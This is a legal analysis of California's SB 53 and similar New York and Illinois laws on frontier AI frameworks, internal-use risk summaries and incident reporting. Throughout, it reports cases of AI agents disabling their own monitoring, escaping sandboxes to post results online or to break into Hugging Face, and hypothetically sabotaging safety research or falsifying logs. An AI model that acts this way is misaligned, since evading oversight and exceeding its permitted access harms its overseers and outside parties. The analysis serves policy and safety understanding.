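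Item 10 does not contain the word "extensively", so it covers the three researchers and their 10,000 copies however item 4 is interpreted. But it sets no deadline, so a company could start using a model and assess the risk the following month without breaching item 10, unless its own framework required an earlier assessment.

Oversight mechanisms presumably include monitoring software, logs, limits on a model's permissions and steps at which a person must approve its actions. A recent case closely fits the phrase. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, notes OpenAI's disclosure in early October 2026 that it had found that agents it deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

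That ability alone does not bring a model within item 10. The item concerns catastrophic risk, and "including" introduces an example of it, so the circumvention must create a real prospect of harm on the statutory scale. An agent that mutes an alert while reformatting a spreadsheet probably creates no such prospect, but one that does so while holding passwords to other companies' networks might. The assessment therefore has to cover both whether the model can avoid being watched and what it could do while nobody was watching.

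In reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the state had singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also adds to the evidence that such behaviour is foreseeable.

The hardest case under item 10 is quiet sabotage of research. Transformer describes how a capable model could falsify figures in its developer's experiments, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards useless ideas. Suppose an internal model corrupts the safety tests for its successor. A year later the company releases the successor, which evades its users' control and causes 60 deaths. The internal model did not directly cause the deaths and may no longer exist.

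The definition of catastrophic risk can cover this chain of events. It requires that the developer's use of "a frontier model" contribute materially to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model", and the text does not require these to be the same model. Here, the developer's use of the first model contributed to the harm, and the second model did the evading. A court could read both phrases as referring to one model, but that would leave out one of the more serious dangers of using AI to build AI. The larger obstacle is that the company would have to find evidence of the sabotage before it could assess the risk.

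The laws cover human misuse inside the company less completely. Researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the safeguards of the public product. Transformer raises the possibility that an employee could use such a model to launch a massive cyberattack. As with an outside criminal, the risk meets the conduct test if the employee leaves the model to work alone, but probably not if the employee directs each step. In the second case, the employee would be breaking the criminal law, but the company's framework would not have to address the danger.

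Theft by an employee falls under item 7, which requires the framework to cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification "by internal or external parties". This duty applies during the months when only staff have access to a model. "Parties" most naturally means people and organisations, so a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would fall more clearly under item 10.

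### The internal-use summary

The framework is public and general, so the state relies on the internal-use summary to learn about particular risks. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

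Because of the word "any", a company that has done no assessment has nothing to summarise. Item 10 limits this loophole, since the company's framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk and the company must then follow it. But the company decides how often to do assessments. If its framework provides for one a year, it may have something to send in only one quarter out of four, and SB 53 does not require it to report that there was nothing new in the other quarters.

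SB 53 also sets no minimum contents for the internal-use summary. By contrast, when a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. A company could describe a 90-page internal-use assessment in two paragraphs, without naming the model or saying how many people use it. The ban on materially false or misleading statements would apply if those paragraphs hid a serious finding. Otherwise, the provisions on the summary give Cal OES no power to demand the assessment itself.

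Timing further weakens the summary, because a company can start using a model before it files. Suppose staff start using a model on 5 January, the company finishes its assessment on 20 January, and its next summary is due on 31 March. If a better model replaces the first on 15 March, the state learns of the risk after it has ended. In California, a company could also specify a six-month schedule, limited only by the requirement that the schedule be reasonable.

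New York and Illinois both reduce that discretion. In New York, the developer may request another schedule, but the new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to it. Morrison Foerster describes a similar requirement for state agency agreement in Illinois. Since the same company will usually file in all three states, the strictest office will probably determine the schedule in practice.

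Cal OES now receives the summaries through a secure online portal for confidential submissions, which also accepts reports of critical safety incidents. When the practitioner's note on Mondaq appeared, the portal was not ready and Cal OES was taking reports through contact details on its website. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of the Cal OES unit that handles the summaries, links to the portal and repeats the statutory sentence about summaries, but gives no guidance on what they should contain or what makes a schedule reasonable.

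### Secrecy and verification

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the state's bill replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to Cal OES. Confidentiality is reasonable because a precise account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help a criminal do the same, and companies may write more frankly if competitors cannot read the result.

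SB 53 restricts access to the summaries inside government as well as outside it. Cal OES must limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 covers incidents, not these summaries. Legislators considering whether to tighten the rules on internal use may therefore never see what companies have told the state about it, even in anonymous form.

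New York's office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Its annual reports, which begin in 2028, may include any information the office thinks relevant to the safety of frontier models. For example, the office could report that four companies had found models disabling their own monitoring, without naming the companies, but New York exempts the summaries themselves from public disclosure.

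The public can read the framework, which must describe how the company generally handles internal use. But the company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could plausibly cite cybersecurity to redact the details of how it monitors its own agents, which an outside expert would most want to check.

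*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims.

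ARI has the stronger case on internal use. Outsiders can test a released model and compare its behaviour with the transparency report, but they cannot test a model that only the company's staff may use. Cal OES receives a summary without the evidence behind it. Singer and colleagues also think the act is incomplete. In their summary, they call on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

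### A model that OpenAI withdrew

A case from July 2026 shows how the provisions might work together. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Among other incidents, the model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

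If OpenAI was using the model extensively, item 4 required it to review the model's safeguards as part of the decision to use it that way. Item 10 would apply even if only a few people were using the model, provided that the risk was catastrophic. Although posting benchmark results injures nobody, a model that can defeat the restrictions on its internet access might do something much worse with that access, and item 10 requires a company to assess that possibility. If OpenAI had made such an assessment, it would have had to send Cal OES a summary on the next scheduled date.

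OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report because it had not deployed the model. The episode became public because the company chose to disclose it. SB 53 would have allowed another company to withdraw a similar model without disclosing the episode, unless it met the separate test for a critical safety incident. Withdrawing the model was also voluntary, unless OpenAI had committed to it in its framework.

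### Whether testing counts as use

A day later OpenAI disclosed a more serious event. During a test of their hacking ability, some of its models had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were not writing code or doing other useful work for OpenAI at the time, which raises the question of whether testing a model counts as using it.

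Whether testing counts as "use" or only as "development" affects only some duties. The definition of catastrophic risk covers both, so risk from testing can qualify either way. Items 2 and 3 of the framework, on capability thresholds and safeguards, apply to any catastrophic risk. But items 4 and 10 and the summary requirement refer specifically to internal use. If testing is only development, a company could leave its most dangerous experiments out of every summary it sends to Cal OES.

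A company could defend that position by pointing out that the definition lists development and use separately, and that testing a model for faults is an ordinary part of development. Item 4 also mentions extensive internal use alongside deployment, which suggests that "use" means putting a model to work.

The definition of "deploy" supports the opposite view. It covers giving a third party access for "use" and other purposes, then excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The drafters would have had less need for that exclusion if evaluation were never a kind of use. They also wrote an exception for some evaluations into the definition of a critical safety incident, but not into item 10. Together with the instruction to read the act liberally, these points make it more likely that testing counts as use, at least when the model can act on real systems during the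 test. A company that leaves tests out of its summaries is therefore taking a legal risk.

How the laws apply to testing by outsiders is even less clear. Letting an independent laboratory evaluate a model does not count as deploying it, because of the exclusion, so no transparency report is due. The evaluation is not obviously internal use either, since the laboratory's staff do not work for the developer, so Item 10 and the summary may not apply. The developer's general duties on catastrophic risk remain, but none of the provisions on internal use or release clearly covers a model that escapes from an evaluator's computers.

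### Laboratories without products

A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, train a frontier model and use it only to build a better one. If the laboratory and its affiliates sell nothing, its revenue is close to zero, so it does not count as a large frontier developer. It does not have to write a framework or send summaries of internal use. It also does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has deployed nothing.

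A company that concentrates on internal use could thus escape most of the rules on internal use. The revenue threshold sensibly spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a laboratory that has plenty of money and no customers. The Department of Technology could address this in its yearly recommendations, since it must consider whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers. A test based on spending or funds raised would cover such a laboratory.

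### Proposals from November 2026

A later press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), announced recommendations that the state require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Such testing would probably begin before release and would not depend on whether internal use was extensive. It would also give the state evidence from someone other than the developer.

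The recommendations also include disclosure of the computing power that developers use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure would roughly measure the extent of internal use, but it would be a poor guide to danger because 10,000 copies of a closely monitored model may be safer than ten copies with unrestricted access.

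Another recommendation would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". If a bill kept that phrase, a company whose model wrote nearly all the code, chose the experiments and interpreted the results could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as allowing government limits on the use of AI to design AI. A bill worded that way would cover that company, along with the ordinary use of a model to write training code. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

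## How a developer's own published framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, and breaking the framework is itself a violation. The text of SB 53 does not forbid a company to keep using a model that deceives its overseers, but if the company's framework does, the state can enforce that rule. For most kinds of misalignment, the company's commitments in its framework matter more than the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

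### From promise to legal duty

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to suspend any internal model that disables its own monitoring until a safety team has reviewed the case. A model does this, but a manager keeps it running to meet a deadline. Before 2026, the company would have broken a public commitment, and the likely consequence would have been bad publicity. Now it has failed to comply with its framework, and California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty.

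The state would have to prove that the framework contained the rule and that the developer broke it, but not that the model hurt anyone or could have hurt more than 50 people. A framework can therefore turn small cases of misalignment into legal matters. For example, a model that rewrites an engineer's tests would normally trigger no duty under SB 53. But if the company's framework requires staff to investigate every model that tampers with a test, ignoring the episode is a violation.

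AGORA's copy of the act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a promise about customer service in the same document would probably not be binding. A rule about tampering with tests should count as part of the framework, because a company could adopt it to catch early signs of more serious problems.

The duty to implement a framework is separate from the duty to comply with it. A company that writes a rule but never assigns anyone to apply it has not implemented it, even if no occasion to apply it has arisen. The penalty provision mentions only a failure to comply, so the state would have trouble penalising the company just for failing to implement the rule. The state would have a stronger case if the framework also described the governance practices that ensure implementation, as item 9 of the statutory list requires, and the company had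 not put them in place.

Some sentences in a framework, such as "We take a layered approach to safety," are almost impossible to break. Statements of current practice are harder to classify. In the security section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI states that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricts their outgoing network connections by default. A company that drops such a practice without amending the text is probably in breach, because the statute requires it to describe how it manages risk and then comply with that description. OpenAI could argue that its statement only describes what it does now, but the duty to comply would mean little if descriptions did not count.

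### What the developer decides

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework says on the ten required subjects. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this a "very light-touch approach", and Anthropic praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures.

A company's most important choice is the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. One company might require extra monitoring once a model can work unaided for eight hours, and another only once it can do so for a month, and both would satisfy the statute. The company also chooses which tests to run and how to respond to the results. Item 5 concerns outside assessors, but OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so OpenAI could go a year without consulting anyone and still comply with that sentence.

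A framework can also contain exceptions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety policy written before SB 53 existed, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If a company put a clause like this in its statutory framework, lowering its safeguards under the clause would count as compliance.

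Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 doesn't require approval or advance notice, but a company must publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. On 1 March, a company could drop its rule about suspending models, then keep a misbehaving model running on 2 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. The public version would still contain the old rule for those four weeks.

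Whether the company broke the law on 2 March depends on which version was its framework that day. The state could argue that the published text binds the company until it publishes a new version, since the company must both publish its framework and comply with it. The company would reply that the 30-day rule allows it to change the framework first and publish the change afterward. The company probably has the better argument, but it would need dated records of its decision to change the framework, and it could not use a later amendment to excuse an earlier breach.

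The act sets no standard for the justification a developer gives for changing its framework. Saying that a rule was slowing research would seem to be enough, provided that was the real reason. Some companies have added their own steps. OpenAI's framework requires material updates to go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Because this requirement is part of the framework, a material change that bypassed the committee would arguably be a breach.

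From 1 January 2027, New York's stricter wording will make vague frameworks harder to defend, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the risk processes apply to models that the company has released "and in some cases internally". That may be adequate in California, which requires only a description of the developer's approach, but a reader in New York should be able to learn which cases. The framework lists California's law and the EU's code of practice among the rules it is meant to satisfy, but not New York's law. The word "handles" also points to what staff actually do, which makes it easier to check a framework against a developer's practice.

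California has few ways to make the choice about detail that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe, because the act gives Cal OES no power to write rules about the content of frameworks. The Attorney General could sue a company for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a court would then have to decide whether the company's framework was too vague to comply. New York's new office can make rules without waiting for a lawsuit.

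### False and misleading statements

SB 53 has two bans on false statements, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act repeats both. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to official filings, so both can apply to blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies.

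Statements outside the framework also have some legal weight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post from 18 November, says that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use. The post is not OpenAI's framework, so if the company later stopped the monitoring, it would not breach the duty to comply with its framework. But if the claim was materially untrue on the day OpenAI published it, the company may have broken the law. A promise the company never meant to keep can also mislead, but that is much harder to prove.

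A statement can be literally true and still misleading. If a company has never looked for sabotage by its models but announces that it has found no evidence of it, most readers will draw the wrong conclusion.

Both bans exempt a mistaken statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the head of safety announces that staff monitor every internal agent. She relies on a dashboard that, because of a bug, shows unmonitored agents as monitored. Her statement is honest and probably reasonable. If an engineer had emailed her about the bug a week earlier and she had not read the message, her statement would still be honest, but a court might well find it unreasonable.

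This good-faith exception covers only statements, and SB 53 has no similar exception for breaking the framework itself. A company that sincerely misreads its own rules could therefore be liable for breaking them, even if it isn't liable for saying that it followed them. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

### Which document binds

The large developers had published safety policies well before SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other companies already followed. Anthropic and OpenAI still wrote separate documents to serve as their statutory frameworks, although designating their existing policies would have been simpler.

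Anthropic released its compliance plan first, in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. According to TensorFeed, the plan is called the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. TensorFeed dates OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to May 2026. That document states that under SB 53 "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". In its announcement, OpenAI described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

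It is less clear which documents bind Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. TensorFeed's table listed only the Frontier Safety Framework for Google DeepMind, with no separate compliance document. If that was still the company's only published framework in late 2026, it must be the statutory one, because otherwise the company would have none. The table does not cover Meta or xAI. For them too, a promise about loss of control in a general safety policy would bind only if the company has adopted that policy as its statutory framework or repeated the promise in a separate one.

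SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, so a company's label may not determine which of its documents are binding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the newer document, which OpenAI identifies as its statutory framework, says that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could argue that both are binding. OpenAI would answer that the statute refers to one framework, that it has clearly identified that framework, and that companies would publish less if every safety document became enforceable. OpenAI's position is probably stronger, except possibly for one appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*. The newer document refers readers to that appendix for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, so a court might treat the appendix as part of the binding text.

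Nolan (2026) was therefore probably right to call the *Preparedness Framework* a voluntary commitment in her July Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. She mentions the EU's requirement to have such a policy but not California's. Her description fits February 2026 much less well, because OpenAI had apparently not yet published its separate statutory document.

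### What OpenAI promised in each document

The table compares OpenAI's two documents, using the April 2025 version of the voluntary one. The table's two cyber thresholds have almost the same wording in both documents.

| | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (statutory) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
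| Loss of control | Several research categories, such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards | A category with three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High": safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Tier 2: no specific safeguard |
| Model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no specific safeguard |
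| Internal use | Covers significant agents that only staff use | Covered "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |

OpenAI's statutory document covers loss of control in more detail. It adopts the EU code's broad definition, which would include a model that hides faults in its work, a case the statute leaves unclear. Tier 2 describes a model that can evade monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. OpenAI has thus accepted in a binding document that covert sabotage is a loss-of-control risk.

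But OpenAI has promised little about what follows. It says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also says that a model within those levels may be approved for continued development and internal use, which implies that a model outside them should not be. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and no tier triggers a particular safeguard or a pause.

OpenAI's treatment of internal use may even fall short of SB 53. Its scope clause covers only models that circumvent oversight, and only in some cases, while item 10 has no such limit. The clause might therefore leave out an internal agent that attacked outside companies without evading any oversight. OpenAI could point to other parts of the document that concern internal use, such as its controls on insider threats, and a court would have to read the text as a whole.

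### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. According to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. It completed 80% of the simulated attacks, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

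For a model rated High for cyber capability, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for strong security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards could include evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, or oversight that stops harmful actions before they take effect.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

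OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous. It reviewed a model's actions separately and did not block them as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. The main question was therefore whether the framework required such safeguards at all.

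OpenAI said its framework did not require the misalignment safeguards for the model. In the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It planned to make this more explicit in future versions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

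The *Preparedness Framework* uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the table column that describes the risk, to describe how models that have long-range autonomy and can bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The neighbouring column lists the safeguards without any such condition.

OpenAI's reading has some support. Each safeguard is presumably meant to reduce the risk listed beside it, and under the framework staff choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If a model cannot work alone for long, that risk may not arise. But the safeguards column, where a reader would look to find out what a High rating requires, states the requirement unconditionally. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The literal reading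 seems better, although OpenAI's is not absurd.

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, its evidence was thin. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this reliably. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

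Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to sabotage AI research. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo also found a low but nonzero rate of covert deception. In the sabotage tests, Apollo instructed the model to do damage on short tasks in a sandbox, so the score is weak evidence of whether it would do so unprompted or undetected.

To win in court, the state would have to show that the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's statutory framework in February, that it required the safeguards, that internal deployment was large-scale and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's own system card is strong evidence that the safeguards were missing. Conceding that the *Preparedness Framework* was the statutory framework would help the state, but disputing it would also be a problem for OpenAI. SB 53 had required a published framework since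 1 January, so if the *Preparedness Framework* was not that document, OpenAI needed to have published another one that was.

The Midas Project argued that, if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, but SB 53 does not quite require that. OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified text and a justification if the note in the system card materially modified the statutory framework, but no deadline applied if the note only explained what the text had always meant. A company can therefore gain time by calling a change a clarification, and a court would have to decide whether the old text could reasonably be read that way.

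The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI later in 2026, after the Hugging Face hack.

### The argument over "Critical"

The dispute resumed in July after the Hugging Face breach, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

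A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, because they had worked on their own over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. He also saw room for dispute, because the flaws might not have covered every level of severity, particularly the most serious kind, which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. That doubt affects only the first route. On the second, the dispute would be over whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard,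 but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was plain. The unreleased model whose withdrawal OpenAI disclosed on 20 July was further evidence of this autonomy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes it as a model trained for long-running tasks, whose failures in internal use the existing tests had missed. After that, OpenAI could hardly say that its newest models lacked the autonomy that triggers the safeguards.

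If the *Preparedness Framework* was voluntary by July, California could not directly enforce its promises on halting or on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's statutory framework puts the same cyber capabilities in Tier 3, which requires no halt. A false public statement about whether the models had reached the Critical threshold could still have broken the law, but declining to answer a reporter would probably not count as one.

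OpenAI made a formal decision about Astra, a later model that was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out Critical capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the classification on 1 September, 25 days later. The company had applied the High level in February because it could not rule it out, but it did not apply the Critical level on that basis in August.

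OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Astra's safeguards addressed misalignment as well as misuse, since OpenAI designed the extra safety work partly to stop the model taking unauthorised actions on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

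Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this kept the promise to halt, because the halt ends when OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra to more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. On the same day, 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version had anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, but the rewrite meant that OpenAI was revising its strictest rule just as the rule began to apply.

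### Do binding promises encourage weak ones?

If the law enforces only the promises a company makes, its lawyers have a reason to advise making fewer. Johnston described the minimum under SB 53 as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. OpenAI's two documents fit this objection quite well, since the voluntary one attaches a halt and specific safeguards to its thresholds and the enforceable one omits nearly all of that.

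Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy looks at first like another example. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

The law is a poor explanation for the rewrite, despite the suggestive timing. Anthropic had already put its statutory commitments in a separate document, so California could not have penalised it for breaking the pledge. Semafor's account suggests that the company did not want to slow down while its competitors kept going. Still, the law did not protect this kind of commitment. Because the pledge was in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could withdraw it without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires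 for a change to the statutory framework.

Anthropic had offered an answer to the objection two months earlier. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes the company as saying that, under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This benefit is real but limited. The press reported at once that the pause pledge had been abandoned, but the publicity did not save it.

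Before 2026, no frontier AI law made the promises in companies' voluntary policies enforceable. A modest binding framework alongside an ambitious voluntary policy is therefore an improvement, unless the law also causes companies to weaken the voluntary policy. Keeping the two documents separate may prevent that, because if breaking any published commitment carried a penalty, OpenAI might never have promised to halt development. The false-statement rule also gives the state some power over the voluntary policies.

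The objection is weakest on which subjects a framework covers, because a company cannot leave internal use or the circumvention of oversight out of its statutory framework, however cautious its lawyers are. OpenAI's voluntary policy treated most loss-of-control risks as areas for further research. Its statutory framework, which it also wrote for the EU, defines loss of control and sets three tiers of capability, but does not specify what the company will do when a model reaches each tier. A rule could require that without dictating the safeguards. New York's new office, for example, could try to use its rulemaking power to make developers state how they will respond when a model crosses each threshold in their frameworks.

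## Which loss-of-control events must be reported

Item 8 of a large developer's framework covers how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The statute itself requires developers to report those incidents, so a company cannot narrow the duty by writing a vaguer framework. The duty also applies to every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to need a framework.

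The three states list the same four kinds of reportable incident, which leave out much that an ordinary reader would call a loss of control. During 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. California's emergency office concluded that the best-known of these events did not have to be reported.

### The four kinds of incident

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, any of the following is a critical safety incident:

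- **Weights incident:** unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Injurious loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception incident:** a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

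Loss of control therefore counts only if somebody is hurt. The injury can be small, since the act requires only "bodily injury", not serious injury, so a burned hand is enough. Damage to property does not count. If a model escapes its developer, runs on outside servers for a month and destroys $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the company has no injurious loss of control to report.

The condition on weights has a similar effect. Suppose thieves steal the weights of a developer's most capable model in March and use them in September to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable only in September, and only if the developer learns that its model was involved, so the state might not know for six months that criminals had the model.

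Catastrophic harm is the hardest of the four to interpret. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises when the catastrophe happens, so the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. But the provision refers only to "harm" and sets no amount, so it could also be read to mean that a catastrophic risk starts to materialise when a dangerous model escapes, and that any harm that follows is reportable. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally supports this wider reading. However, it would make the injury condition on loss of control almost pointless, because an escape that posed a catastrophic risk and damaged a single computer would already be reportable.

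The drafting history also favours the narrow reading. A press release on the California State Senate website, apparently about an earlier version of the bill, listed "loss of model control" among the incidents to report within 15 days, without mentioning injury. That summary may have simplified the text, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that later amendments, made to answer opponents, reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". A court would struggle to undo that choice through interpretation.

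### The deception incident

Only the deception incident can be reportable when nobody has been harmed, but an event must meet all three of the statute's conditions to qualify.

The model must deceive its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that writes false entries in its activity log so that a monitoring program detects nothing unusual meets this condition. A model that openly switches the program off has subverted monitoring but perhaps not deceived anyone. The provision also doesn't cover deception of users, such as a model lying to a hospital about its control of the ventilators, although the definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the control of a "developer or user".

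The deception must also take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is sensible, because if researchers test whether a model will lie to them and it does, the lie is a test result rather than an accident. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer, so it would not cover a model that falsifies its logs during a mathematics test.

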